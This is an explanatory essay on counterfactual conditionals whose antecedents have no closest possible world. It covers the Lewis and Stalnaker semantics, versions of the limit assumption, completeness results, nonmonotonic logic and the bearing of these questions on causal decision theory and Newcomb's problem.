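# Counterfactuals with no closest antecedent world and their use in decision theory

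## Possible worlds, counterfactuals and expected utility

A counterfactual is a conditional that says what would be so if something, usually false, were so. An example published by the philosopher David Lewis in 1973 concerns a line exactly one inch long. How long would it have been if it had been longer than an inch? On the theory that Lewis and Robert Stalnaker made standard, the answer is the line's length in the situation most like the actual one in which it is longer than an inch. A situation with a 1.01-inch line is closer to the actual one than a situation with a 1.1-inch line, and a situation with a 1.001-inch line is closer still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Constraints on Similarity* generalizes this. For every length of 1 + x inches, there is a positive number y smaller than x, and so a closer situation in which the line measures 1 + y inches. There is therefore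 no closest situation.

On one rule, a counterfactual is true when its then-clause holds in every closest situation where its if-clause holds. If there are no closest situations, every counterfactual about the longer line comes out true, including both that it would have been a mile long and that it would have been two miles long. Lewis (1981), in *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals*, called this kind of result absurd. Another rule uses the single closest situation, so it can't be applied when there isn't one. The problem also affects causal decision theory, one of the two main accounts of rational choice, because on that account the merit of an act depends on what would happen if the agent performed it.

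### Worlds and how they resemble one another

A possible world is a complete way things could be, and the actual world is one of them. Stalnaker's *Possible Worlds* begins with Leibniz's view that the universe is one of infinitely many possible worlds in the mind of God. Modern logicians use possible worlds without the theology. They identify a proposition with the set of worlds where it is true, so "the line is longer than an inch" is the set of all worlds where the line is longer than an inch. Two propositions are consistent when their sets overlap, and one implies the other when its set is contained in the other's. A world where A is true is called an A-world. "If A were so, B would be so" is written A □→ B, where A is the antecedent and B is the consequent.

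Lewis opens *Counterfactuals* with the sentence "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over" and reads it as a claim about worlds where kangaroos have no tails but which otherwise resemble ours. The truth of A □→ B therefore depends only on A-worlds that are close enough to ours, and how close is close enough has to depend on A. Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, points out that a match might be such that it would light if struck, yet would not light if soaked in water overnight and then struck. This could not happen if counterfactuals were claims about every A-world in some fixed set, since every world where the match is soaked and then struck is also a world where it is struck. The nearest worlds where the match is struck are worlds where it is dry, and those where it is wet are further away.

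For each world i, a similarity ordering ranks the possible worlds by how closely they resemble i in the respects that matter. Lewis considers whether I would find a penny if I searched my pocket. If there is a penny in my pocket, the counterfactual is true, because a world where I search and find nothing differs needlessly from the actual world. If the pocket is empty, the counterfactual is false, because the pocket is also empty in the imagined situation.

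The notation j <ᵢ k means that world j differs less from world i than world k does. The relation must be transitive (if j is closer than k, and k is closer than l, then j is closer than l) and asymmetric (two worlds cannot each be closer than the other). Theorists disagree about what else to require. Stalnaker rules out ties. Lewis permits them but requires any two worlds to be comparable, and John Pollock permits ties without requiring comparability.

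"Resemblance" is vague, as Lewis concedes in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*. He replies that counterfactuals are vague in the same places, so this vagueness is no objection to analysing them in terms of resemblance. One cannot avoid the vagueness by changing a single fact and holding everything else fixed. If Caesar had stayed north of the Rubicon, something else would also have had to be different, such as his ambitions, the orders his camp received that day or the splash of oars in the water, and context helps to settle what.

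Lewis also warns against trusting offhand impressions of similarity. Some respects of comparison may carry no weight, just as the ratio of vowels to consonants carries none when one compares the philosophical writings of Wittgenstein and Heidegger. In the line example, anyone who gives no weight to differences of less than a hundredth of an inch will find many closest worlds, with lines just over an inch long.

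Philosophers widely accept centering, the constraint that every world is closer to itself than any other world is, since a world does not differ from itself at all. So when A is actually true, the closest A-world is the actual world, and A □→ B is true if and only if B is. This supports ordinary reasoning such as "If George were caught, he would face years in prison; he has been caught; so he faces years in prison." A weaker version, which lets other worlds tie with the actual one, supports the same reasoning. But only the stronger version makes A □→ B true whenever A and B are both true. Some philosophers find that too generous, and Lewis described himself as only "on the whole persuaded" of the stronger version.

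### One selected world, or a nest of spheres

Stalnaker began by asking how people decide whether to accept a conditional. Adapting a suggestion by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, he answered that they add the antecedent to their beliefs, make any changes needed to keep those beliefs consistent, and then check whether the consequent follows. To explain when a conditional is true, rather than when people accept it, he replaced the adjusted beliefs with a possible world. His selection function, f, takes an antecedent A and a world i and returns one world, f(A, i). The counterfactual A □→ B is true at i if and only if B is true at f(A, i).

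The function has to satisfy four conditions:

- A is true at f(A, i).
- The function returns the "absurd world", a dummy where every contradiction is true, only if A is impossible.
- If A is already true at i, then f(A, i) is i itself, which is centering again.
- If B is true at the world selected for C, and C is true at the world selected for B, then the function selects the same world for both. This stops it from ranking one world ahead of another for one antecedent and behind it for a different antecedent.

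These conditions allow a selection function to return, say, the world with a 1.1-inch line when the antecedent is "the line is longer than an inch". But this function doesn't track resemblance in length, because it selects the 1.1-inch world over the 1.05-inch world. Any other choice has the same problem, so a theory can't both use a selection function and always prefer worlds that are more similar in length.

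Selecting a single world also means that either A □→ B or A □→ not-B is true for any B, since B is either true or false at that world. Logicians call this principle conditional excluded middle. It fits how people argue. Stalnaker observes that someone who wants to deny "If Kennedy were alive today, we wouldn't be in this Vietnam mess" says that if Kennedy were alive we *would* be in it, as though those were the only two options.

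Lewis thought the principle false, and his counterexample supposes that the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, had been compatriots. Worlds where both are French may resemble ours as closely as worlds where both are Italian. If so, it seems wrong to say that they would both have been French if they had been compatriots, and just as wrong to say that they would not. Stalnaker later replied that our usage doesn't settle which of the tied worlds to select. However we settle it, one of the two counterfactuals is true, so their disjunction is true even though neither is determinately true.

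The word "might" raises a second difficulty. Lewis took "if A, it might be that not B" to be the denial of "if A, it would be that B". This is hard to combine with conditional excluded middle, because together they leave almost no difference between "might" and "would". Mandelkern (2018), in *Talking About Worlds*, argues that Lewis's link should be dropped because it clashes with the confidence people place in conditionals, and that the same judgments support conditional excluded middle. If that is right, it helps Stalnaker with ties such as Bizet and Verdi, where one can imagine choosing between two closest worlds. It does not by itself help with the line, where there are no closest worlds to choose from.

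Lewis replaced the single selected world with nested spheres of worlds around the actual world. Every world in a sphere is closer to actuality than any world outside it, and the innermost sphere contains only the actual world, a condition called centering. To evaluate A □→ B, we find the smallest sphere that contains any A-worlds and check whether B holds at every A-world in it. This allows several A-worlds to tie for closest. If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they might both have been French or both Italian, and worlds of each kind first appear in the same sphere. So "they would have been French" and "they would have been Italian" are both false, but "they would have been French or Italian" is true.

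In the line example, let one sphere extend to worlds where the line is 1.1 inches long, a smaller one to worlds where it is 1.01 inches long, and so on inward. Each sphere contains worlds where the line is longer than an inch, but so does a smaller sphere inside it, so there is no smallest sphere containing such worlds. Lewis worded the full truth condition so that it does not require one.

### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

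Decision theorists compare acts by their expected utility: the average of the values of an act's possible outcomes, with each value weighted by the probability of that outcome if the agent performs the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the idea with a student who is wondering whether to study for an exam. Put numbers on it. Passing is worth 100 to the student and studying costs 20 in effort. The probability of passing is 0.9 with study and 0.4 without. Then:

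- Studying: 0.9 × (100 − 20) + 0.1 × (0 − 20) = 72 − 2 = 70.
- Not studying: 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40.

The student in the encyclopedia's example should study because studying makes passing more likely. At first, the student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether they are going to pass or fail, so they had better not bother. This reasoning mistakenly treats the result as fixed regardless of whether they study.

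The phrase "probability of passing if he studies" is ambiguous. A natural reading is the conditional probability, which is the probability of passing *and* studying divided by the probability of studying. This measures how strongly studying is evidence for passing, but one event can be evidence for another without causing it. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads becomes more probable on the next toss, though the first toss has no influence on the second.

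In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb, this gap leads to a conflict about what to do. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

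| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and dollars measure utility. Using conditional probabilities, the expected utility of taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and that of taking both is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. With these payoffs, taking one box has the higher expected utility whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent.

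Another way to calculate the expected values starts from the fact that the money is already in the box or it is not, and nothing the agent does will change that. If p is the probability that the money is there, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The essay *Can you control the past?* stresses that the second sum is $1,000 larger no matter what p is.

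Evidential decision theory uses the first calculation, and causal decision theory uses the second. A causal decision theorist asks what would happen if the agent performed the act. An evidential decision theorist weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act. *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* summarizes the evidential approach as preferring the acts you would be most glad to learn you had performed, and quotes the evidential theorist Richard Jeffrey's remark that "you make the news".

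Neither side has won the argument. One-boxers point out that people who take one box tend to leave with a million dollars, and question why taking both would be rational. Two-boxers answer that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that anyone who leaves the transparent box behind could have had another $1,000. The same structure appears outside science fiction, whenever some condition produces both a bad outcome and a tempting habit that is harmless in itself. The habit is then evidence of the bad outcome but does not cause it.

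Causal decision theory relies on counterfactuals. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that someone weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if he performed each act, and they build expected utility from the probabilities of such conditionals. Disputes about the logic of counterfactuals therefore matter in practice. If it is neither true that a coin would land heads if I flipped it nor true that it would land tails, the probabilities of the two conditionals may not add up to one, in which case expected utility is no longer a true weighted average.

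A missing closest world could cause a more serious problem than that. An agent performs at most one of the options under consideration. Centering makes the actual world the closest one for that option, but every other option needs a non-actual world. Suppose a draughtswoman is deciding whether to accept a job that pays $10 for drawing a line longer than an inch, less $1 for every tenth of an inch over an inch. If she drew such a line, she would earn less than $10, but for any particular sum below $10, there are closer worlds where she earns more.

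She could reply that she will aim at some definite length, never just at "a line longer than an inch". That helps, but it may only move the question, because her hand is not perfectly steady and even a carefully chosen act leaves some details open. She could also take $10 as the figure, since the sums approach it, although she does not collect the full $10 in any world where her line is longer than an inch. But this fails if the terms change so that she receives $10 when the first non-zero digit of the excess, written as a decimal fraction of an inch, is odd, and nothing when it is even. An excess of 0.03 inches earns her $10, 0.02 earns her nothing, and 0.003 earns her $10 again. There is still no closest world that would settle her earnings, and they no longer approach any one sum, because both results occur arbitrarily close to an inch.

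## When an antecedent has no closest world

There are countless worlds where the draughtswoman draws a line longer than an inch, but none of them is closest. Lewis calls the assumption that this never happens the "limit assumption". A world j is a closest A-world to i if j is an A-world and there is no A-world k such that k <ᵢ j. According to the limit assumption, if the ordering around i contains any A-worlds, then at least one of them is a closest A-world to i. (Lewis lets an ordering leave out worlds that are too remote to matter.) A limit failure is a case where the ordering contains A-worlds but none of them is closest.

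The line violates the assumption as follows. Let i be the actual world, where the line is exactly one inch long.

1. Suppose that j is a closest world where the line is longer than an inch. Its length in j is 1 + x inches, for some x greater than 0.
2. Let y be half of x, so that y is smaller than x but still greater than 0.
3. Take a world k that differs from i no more than j does in other respects, but where the line is 1 + y inches long. Since y is greater than 0, the line in k is also longer than an inch.
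4. Since y is smaller than x, the line in k is nearer to its actual length. So k <ᵢ j, and j was not a closest world after all.

The argument works for any j, so no world is closest.

The argument assumes that there is no gap in the possible lengths just above an inch, and that every difference in length, however small, affects how close a world is to ours. One might question both assumptions. Lewis gave a parallel example about being over seven feet tall and conceded that it might have exceptions. Perhaps a change in one gene would have made him slightly taller than seven feet, while any height between that and seven feet would have required changes in many genes. The one-gene world might then be closest, even though he is shorter in some of the others.

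Whether there is a closest world also depends on the wording of the antecedent. If it were "the line is at least 1.1 inches long", a world with a line of exactly 1.1 inches would be closest. "Longer than an inch" has no closest world because the lengths it covers run all the way down to one inch without including it. This problem does not arise for quantities that come in steps. If a candidate had won more votes, the closest worlds would presumably be those where she won one more.

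### Ties, impossible antecedents and finite sets of worlds

A limit failure, where an antecedent has no closest world, is easy to confuse with a tie, where it has several. Which one occurs depends on the ordering of worlds as well as on the sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a 32-year-old speaker who says "If I were older...". If it doesn't matter how much older, all the worlds where the speaker is older are equally close, so they tie, as with Bizet and Verdi. But if every extra second of age makes a world less close, no world is closest, because for any age above the speaker's present one there is a smaller age that is also above it.

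The uniqueness assumption excludes ties, and the limit assumption excludes limit failures. One can accept either without the other. Lewis's treatment of Bizet and Verdi, for example, needs ties but would still work if the limit assumption were true. Stalnaker's selection function needs both assumptions.

An impossible antecedent, such as "if there were a largest prime number", has no closest world for a different reason: there is no world where it is true. This doesn't violate the limit assumption, which only concerns antecedents that are true somewhere in the ordering. Lewis and Stalnaker both make every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent true. That policy can be disputed, and it matters for agents that can prove what they will do, but it has some appeal, since if we are to suppose the impossible, we may as well suppose anything. That reasoning doesn't apply to the line, which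 could easily have been longer, but a rule that checks only the closest worlds treats the two cases alike.

Limit failure requires infinitely many A-worlds. Suppose there are only n A-worlds, and start from any one of them. If it is not closest, move to a closer A-world, and repeat. The path can never return to an earlier world, because by transitivity that world would then be closer than itself, which would violate asymmetry. So the path must stop after at most n − 1 moves, and it can only stop at a closest A-world. The argument works even if the ordering contains ties or incomparable worlds.

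An antecedent can be true in infinitely many worlds and still have a closest one. If lines could only be a whole number of inches long, there would be infinitely many lengths above an inch, and two inches would be the closest.

Modelling the situation with a finite list of worlds guarantees a closest world, but the answer then depends on which list the modeller chooses. With lengths listed in tenths of an inch, the line would have been 1.1 inches long if it had been longer than an inch; with lengths listed in hundredths, it would have been 1.01 inches long. Unless there is some reason to prefer one list, the modeller's choice makes the answer arbitrary.

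### Which sets of worlds need a closest member?

The limit assumption has several versions, though philosophers and linguists often write as if there were only one. *The Limit Assumption* (Kaufmann 2017) collects thirteen statements of it, mostly from linguists, which differ over which sets of worlds must have a closest member. The assumption is meant to justify using a simple rule, on which A □→ B is true if B is true at all the closest A-worlds, in place of a more careful rule that the linguist Angelika Kratzer adopted from Lewis. On the careful rule, A □→ B is true if, for every A-world, there is an A-world at least as close where B is true, and B is also true at every A-world closer still. Kaufmann asks what an ordering must be like for the two rules to agree.

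The obvious requirement, that the set of A-worlds have at least one closest member, is enough if any two worlds are comparable, but not otherwise. Kaufmann's counterexample uses numbers for worlds, but a line can show the same pattern. Suppose that the actual line is black, and that nothing settles how to weigh a difference in colour against a difference in length. Let the antecedent be "the line is red or longer than an inch". A world with a red one-inch line is a closest A-world, because no A-world is closer. A world with a black line longer than an inch is never closest, because there is always one with a slightly shorter black line. The simple rule therefore implies that if the line had been red or longer than an inch, it would have been red. This is false under the careful rule, because one can move from a black line of 1.1 inches to one of 1.01 inches and so on, without ever reaching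 a red one.

A much stronger proposal is that every non-empty set of worlds must have a closest member. Kaufmann shows that this requirement makes the rules agree but is stronger than necessary. For example, the two rules agree about the antecedent "the line is at least an inch long" because the actual world is closer than every other A-world. They agree even though the A-worlds with lines longer than an inch form a set with no closest member.

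Kaufmann finds that exactly the right requirement for the careful rule is that every A-world has a closest A-world at least as close as itself. "At least an inch" meets this requirement, but "red or longer" does not, because no closest world is at least as close as a world with a longer black line.

Kaufmann also found a slip in a 1981 proof by Lewis. Lewis started from an arbitrary A-world, considered only the A-worlds at least as close as that one, and inferred from the limit assumption that one of these must be closest. But the limit assumption as Lewis stated it guarantees only that some world is closest among all the A-worlds, and that world may not be comparable with the starting world. The slip doesn't affect Lewis's own theory, where all worlds are comparable, but it matters for theories like Kratzer's, where some are not.

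Whether even this requirement is right depends on the rule. Kaufmann adapts an example from the philosopher Eric Swanson, in which the ordering ranks worlds by how good they are rather than how similar. Kim has a series of love affairs, none of which lasts. After each one, Kim can stay alone, marry that lover or find another. Marrying and finding another are both better than staying alone, and neither is better than the other. A marriage is always available, and no world is better than one where Kim marries, so under the careful rule Kim must get married. But Kim could also keep finding new lovers forever, with each step an improvement, and never marry. Swanson finds it counterintuitive that Kim must marry and proposes a different rule. For the simple rule to agree with Swanson's, the limit assumption would have to be that every path of better and better worlds, followed as far as it goes,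 includes a best one.

These distinctions don't help with the original line, where only length varies and all the worlds are comparable. There is no closest world where the line is longer than an inch, so every version that applies to such worlds fails.

### Sentences and propositions

Another ambiguity in the logic of counterfactuals is whether propositions that no sentence expresses must also have closest worlds. There may be such propositions if any set of worlds counts as a proposition. Kocurek shows in *Is Stalnaker's Semantics Complete?* (forthcoming in *Erkenntnis*) that the answer determines whether Stalnaker's theory has a complete proof system, meaning one that can derive everything that follows from a set of premises.

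The proof uses an infinite list of sentences. Kocurek's sentences are abstract, but as an illustration, let pₙ stand for "the line is 1 + 1/n inches long". The line is then 2 inches long if p₁ is true, 1½ if p₂ is true and 1⅓ if p₃ is true. For every n, the list includes the claim that pₙ is possible and the counterfactual "if pₙ or pₙ₊₁ were true, pₙ would be false". So if the line were 2 or 1½ inches long, it would not be 2 inches long; if it were 1½ or 1⅓ inches long, it would not be 1½; and so on.

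Any finite part of this list can be true, since it only needs finitely many lengths, each closer than the one before. But the whole list can't be true if every proposition must have a closest world. It is possible that at least one of the pₙ is true, so this proposition has a closest world, and some particular pₙ is true there. That world must still be among the closest when we consider only pₙ and pₙ₊₁, because leaving out other worlds can't make it less close. This contradicts the list, which requires pₙ to be false in all the closest worlds where pₙ or pₙ₊₁ is true.

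A proof can use only finitely many premises, and no finite part of the list leads to a contradiction. So no sound proof system can derive a contradiction from the whole list, even though one follows from it. This result doesn't depend on whether ties are possible. In *Sequence and Consequence* (2024), Cian Dorr and Matthew Mandelkern made the same observation about the version without ties. Their models of Stalnaker's logic use well-orderings, in which every non-empty set of worlds has a first member. This rules out limit failure, but if there is a world for every possible length of the line, a well-ordering must sometimes put a world with a longer line ahead of one with a shorter line, even when both lines are longer than the actual one.

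Stalnaker and Richmond Thomason had nonetheless proved the theory complete around 1970. Kocurek explains that there is no conflict, because they required closest worlds only for antecedents that some sentence of the formal language expresses. Sentences in that language are finite and built with "not", "and" and "if", so there may be no sentence that means "p₁ or p₂ or p₃ or...". This weaker requirement then doesn't apply to that proposition, and the contradiction disappears. Stalnaker used the stronger requirement in later work. Lewis concluded from such completeness proofs that the limit assumption makes no difference to the logic of counterfactuals, but this is true only of the weaker version.

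Despite the incompleteness, every individual sentence that is true in all of Stalnaker's models is provable, and few people reason from infinite lists of premises. Kocurek still considers the incompleteness a drawback, because each premise on such a list is an ordinary finite sentence.

Anyone who adopts the weaker requirement to avoid the problem has to explain why limit failures should occur only for propositions that no sentence expresses. "The line is longer than an inch" is an English sentence, and it is an example of limit failure. *Incompleteness in Quantified Conditional Logic* (2026), which deals with languages that have words for "all" and "some", distinguishes two limit assumptions and points out that Lewis's models can violate even the weaker one.

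### Does context remove the problem?

Stalnaker's main reply to the line example is that people rarely care about every difference in length. In most conversations, differences below some threshold don't affect how close a world is. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests a millimetre for the line. The endless sequence then becomes a tie among the worlds where the excess length is below the threshold, and Stalnaker can treat this tie like the one in the Bizet and Verdi example.

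This seems right about much ordinary talk. It also helps with the draughtswoman whose pay depends on the first non-zero digit of the excess, though it doesn't settle what she would earn. She would get $10 for some excesses below a millimetre and nothing for others, so there are closest worlds, but her pay differs among them.

In some contexts, every difference in length, however small, affects how close a world is to the actual one. Stalnaker holds that in such a context it is inappropriate to say "if the line were more than an inch long", just as it is to speak of "the shortest line longer than one inch". There is no such line, and the selection function is undefined for the antecedent.

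Kocurek objects that some conditionals with this antecedent sound fine in exactly those contexts. Suppose a rod has to fit a one-inch slot, and any excess length would make it useless. It is then appropriate to say, "If the rod were more than an inch long, it would be too long for our purposes." This also looks true, since the rod is too long in every world where the antecedent holds. The comparison with "the shortest line" doesn't explain why this conditional sounds fine. Someone who uses that phrase is trying to pick out a particular line that doesn't exist, whereas someone who talks about the rod need not have any particular length in mind.

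Kocurek also considers a less concessive reading of Stalnaker, on which "the line is more than an inch long" doesn't express its usual proposition in these contexts. On that reading, there might be limit failures that no sentence can express. But outside a conditional, the sentence seems to have its usual meaning. It is false of a one-inch line, and it could have been true.

In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), Alan Hájek raises a different objection to the line example. He changes Lewis's "over seven feet tall" to "at least seven feet tall". The ordering that was supposed to produce a limit failure now has a closest height, which makes "If I were at least seven feet tall, I would be exactly seven feet tall" true. Hájek finds this absurdly specific, and notes that Lewis had criticized Stalnaker for favouring one nationality over another in the case of Bizet and Verdi. He concludes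 that the limit assumption should be reinstated, but also argues that counterfactuals should be based on conditional chances instead of similarity.

The example counts against ranking worlds by exact height, but it is less clear that it supports the limit assumption. The "at least" case satisfies that assumption and still gives the unwelcome answer that the person would be exactly seven feet tall. Ignoring differences under a millimetre helps only a little, because someone who were at least seven feet tall would then be within a millimetre or so of seven feet, which is still oddly precise. Avoiding this would take a much coarser ordering, perhaps one on which a few inches make no difference.

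### Limit failure without degrees

Lewis returned to the limit assumption in 1981. He accepted that it has advantages, including a simpler truth condition, but thought it would probably conflict with any account of where the ordering comes from. The philosopher John Pollock had concluded from the line example that the ordering should not be based on a weighted sum of degrees of similarity. Lewis thought this underestimated the problem, because the limit assumption can also fail when each respect of similarity is all-or-nothing and no respect is weighed against another.

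The example uses what Lewis calls premise semantics, in which we start from a set of true propositions about the actual world and keep as many of them as we can when we suppose the antecedent. Lewis states the example for any infinite set of independent propositions, which we can illustrate with an endless row of numbered lamps, all lit. The premises are "lamp 1 is lit", "lamp 2 is lit" and so on, and any combination of lit and unlit lamps is possible. World j is closer than world k if every lamp lit in k is also lit in j, and at least one more lamp is lit in j. A world where only the odd-numbered lamps are out is not comparable with one where only the even-numbered lamps are out, because each has lit lamps that are out in the other.

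Now suppose that infinitely many lamps were out. If we take any such world and light one of the dark lamps, infinitely many are still out, so the antecedent is still true. The new world is closer because it keeps all the old premises and one more. We can repeat this without end, so there is no closest world where infinitely many lamps are out, and no largest set of premises that we can keep. Lewis proves that whenever an ordering and a set of premises correspond in this way, the limit assumption holds for both or for neither.

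Stalnaker's kind of threshold does not help here, because a lamp is either lit or not. To get a closest world, we would have to ignore infinitely many whole lamps. This would be a strange way to treat a supposition about lamps going out, because the closest worlds would then be those where every lamp we pay attention to is lit and all the dark ones are among those we ignore.

Lewis calls this general approach coarse-graining. It imitates the finite case by ignoring most of the countless respects in which worlds differ. He regards it as a formal option but leaves open whether it can be part of an intuitively adequate analysis of counterfactuals.

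The lamp example is weak in a different way, because its antecedent mentions infinity and people seldom suppose that infinitely many independent facts were otherwise. The line example has a much more ordinary antecedent, but it produces a limit failure only if tiny differences in length matter. Lewis has shown that limit failures follow from some natural ways of ordering worlds, and Stalnaker has given a plausible reason why they should be uncommon in conversation. The example of the rod that must fit the slot is perhaps the best evidence that they also occur outside philosophers' examples, since both its antecedent and its demand for precision are familiar. But it shows only that we need a rule that makes one obvious counterfactual true, not that the rod would have had no particular length.

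One defence of the limit assumption appeals to the limits of language. In *Expressible Semantics for Expressible Counterfactuals*, Chemla (2010) studied a version of premise semantics in which every premise must be a proposition that some sentence expresses. Chemla proved that this restricted theory is strictly less powerful than the unrestricted one, even if we look only at the truth values of expressible counterfactuals, and concluded that this casts doubt on the defence. The result doesn't show that the limit assumption is false, but it does mean that we can't set aside inexpressible propositions just because nobody will ever use one as an antecedent. As premises, they can still affect whether the counterfactuals people express are true.

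Lewis advises staying neutral on whether there are closest worlds and using a truth condition that works either way. The lamps illustrate a drawback of this approach. On Lewis's condition, each lamp, taken singly, would still be lit if infinitely many lamps were out, yet they could not all be lit in that case. Results of this kind led Pollock and Hans Herzberger to defend the limit assumption.

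## Truth conditions that do not need a closest world, and what they cost

Anyone who gives up the limit assumption also needs a new rule for counterfactuals. The simple rule checks only the closest A-worlds. If A is "the line is longer than an inch", there are no closest A-worlds, so any claim about all of them is automatically true. The rule therefore makes every counterfactual with this antecedent true, including "if the line had been longer than an inch, it would not have been longer than an inch" (A □→ not-A).

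This last result is especially damaging because logicians often use counterfactuals to define possibility, so that A is possible if and only if A □→ not-A is false. Under the simple rule, a line slightly longer than an inch is therefore impossible, just as a largest prime number is.

### Lewis's truth condition

Under Lewis's remedy, if there are any A-worlds, A □→ B is true if and only if some A-world where B is true is closer than every A-world where B is false. If there are no A-worlds, the counterfactual is true, as before. In terms of spheres, the first condition requires a sphere that contains A-worlds and in which every A-world is a B-world. It need not be the smallest sphere that contains A-worlds, so it doesn't matter if there is no smallest one.

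Suppose that only the line's length affects how close a world is. Then if the line had been longer than an inch, it would have been under two inches long, because a world where it is 1.5 inches long is closer than every world where it is two inches or longer. But it is false that if the line had been longer than an inch, it would have been a mile long. For any world with a mile-long line, there is a closer one where the line is longer than an inch but shorter than a mile.

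| If the line had been longer than an inch, it would have been... | Simple rule | Lewis's condition |
|---|---|---|
| longer than an inch | true | true |
| an inch long or shorter | true | false |
| under two inches long | true | true |
| a mile long | true | false |
| exactly 1.1 inches long | true | false |
| too long for a one-inch slot | true | true |

The last row is the rod case. Both rules make its counterfactual true, but Lewis's condition does so for the right reason, which is that the rod is too long in every world where it is longer than an inch. When there are closest A-worlds and all worlds are comparable, the two rules always agree, because any closest A-world can serve as the world that Lewis's condition requires.

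### Worlds that cannot be compared

Lewis's condition can give the wrong result when some worlds are not comparable. In the endless row of lamps, all lit, one world is closer than another if it has all the same lamps lit and at least one more. The counterfactual "if lamp 1 or lamp 2 were out, exactly one lamp would be out" seems true, since the two closest worlds where the antecedent is true are the one where only lamp 1 is out and the one where only lamp 2 is out. But Lewis's condition makes it false, because neither of these worlds is closer than every world where the antecedent is true and more than one lamp is out. The first is not comparable with the world where lamps 2 and 3 are out, and the second is not comparable with the world where lamps 1 and 3 are out.

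In 1981 Lewis therefore proposed a more general condition, the careful rule that Kaufmann later studied. It requires that from any A-world, we can stay there or move to a closer A-world so that B is true where we end up and at every A-world closer still. This gives the right result for the lamps. From any world where lamp 1 is out, we can move to the world where only lamp 1 is out, unless we are already there, and no closer world makes the antecedent true. The same goes for lamp 2. *Counterfactuals, the standard theory*, a set of notes, attributes part of the condition's complexity to not assuming that there are closest worlds. For the line, where all worlds are comparable, the condition gives the same answers as Lewis's original one.

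Lewis himself found a drawback in the general condition. Some theorists think certain worlds are incomparable. Others think any two worlds are comparable but speakers haven't settled how, so a counterfactual is definitely true only if it is true on every way of filling in the missing comparisons. Both groups count the same counterfactuals as definitely true if there are finitely many worlds, but they may not if there are infinitely many.

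Lewis's example has one A-world for every integer, and B is true at the even-numbered ones. Each even-numbered world is closer than the next odd-numbered one (0 is closer than 1, 2 than 3, and so on), and no other comparisons hold. Every even-numbered world is then a closest A-world, so A □→ B is true. If we fill in the missing comparisons by making every world closer than all those with higher numbers, the original comparisons still hold, but there is no longer a closest A-world, because the negative numbers run down without end. B alternates between true and false all the way down, so A □→ B is false. Settling comparisons that speakers had left open can therefore be enough to create a limit failure.

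### The limit variant in nonmonotonic logic

The same problem arises in nonmonotonic logic, which studies conclusions that new information can overturn. For example, we might conclude that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. One approach ranks situations by how normal they are and accepts a conclusion if it holds in all the most normal situations where the premises are true. Schlechta (2006), in *Domain Closure Conditions and Definability Preservation*, observes that there may be no most normal situations, because of an infinite chain of ever more normal ones. Schlechta's solution, called the limit variant, accepts whatever holds "from a certain level onward".

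Gabbay and Schlechta (2018), in *Conditionals and modularity in general logics*, define these levels using what they call a minimizing initial segment. Let X be the set of situations where the premises are true. A subset Y of X is a minimizing initial segment if it meets two requirements:

- For every situation in X, there is one in Y that is at least as good.
- If a situation is in Y, then every better situation in X is also in Y.

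A conclusion follows from the premises if it holds throughout some segment of this kind. The worlds where the line is longer than an inch but shorter than 1.1 inches form one segment, and those where it is longer than an inch but shorter than 1.01 inches form another. If the ordering is transitive, this test is equivalent to Lewis's general condition. If B is true throughout a segment, then from any A-world we can reach a world in the segment, and every A-world closer than that one is also in the segment, so Lewis's condition holds. Conversely, if Lewis's condition holds, the worlds it lets us reach, together with all closer A-worlds, form a segment where B is true throughout.

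If B and C each follow from the premises, they should also follow together. When B holds throughout one segment and C throughout another, both hold throughout the overlap, and with a transitive ordering the overlap is also a segment. Gabbay and Schlechta show with four situations that this can fail if the ordering is not transitive. They also repeat Schlechta's earlier result that, when the ordering is transitive and a single formula states the premises, some ordering with most normal situations yields exactly the same logic. With a transitive ordering, then, the limit variant adds nothing to reasoning from a finite set of premises, since one can always join them into a single formula.

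Infinitely many segments, however, may have no member in common. For example, no line is longer than an inch but shorter than all of 1.1 inches, 1.01 inches, 1.001 inches and so on.

### Consequences that cannot all be true

On Lewis's condition, if the line had been longer than an inch, it would have been under 1 + 1/n inches long, for every positive whole number n. This holds for each n because a world where the line is 1 + 1/(2n) inches long is closer to the actual world than any world where it is 1 + 1/n inches or longer. But the line would also have been longer than an inch, and any length over an inch exceeds 1 + 1/n inches once n is large enough. So infinitely many things would have been true of the line that cannot all be true together.

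Any finite number of them can be true together, since a line that meets the strictest of finitely many limits also meets the others. Logicians call such a collection ω-inconsistent. Herzberger (1979), in *Counterfactuals and consistency*, raised this difficulty for Lewis's theory. Bacon (2020), in *Counterfactuals, Infinity and Paradox*, illustrates it with a person under six feet tall who supposes that they were over six feet, and calls such cases "counterfactual pathologies".

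The same difficulty affects the question of how long the line would have been. Worlds where the line is between 1 and 1.1 inches long are closer than any world where it is exactly 1.1 inches long. So on Lewis's condition, if the line had been longer than an inch, it would not have been exactly 1.1 inches long. Lewis also treats "it might have been 1.1 inches long" as the denial of "it would not have been 1.1 inches long", so the first is false. The same reasoning applies to every length above an inch, so on Lewis's account the line would have had some length above an inch, but there is no such length that it might have had.

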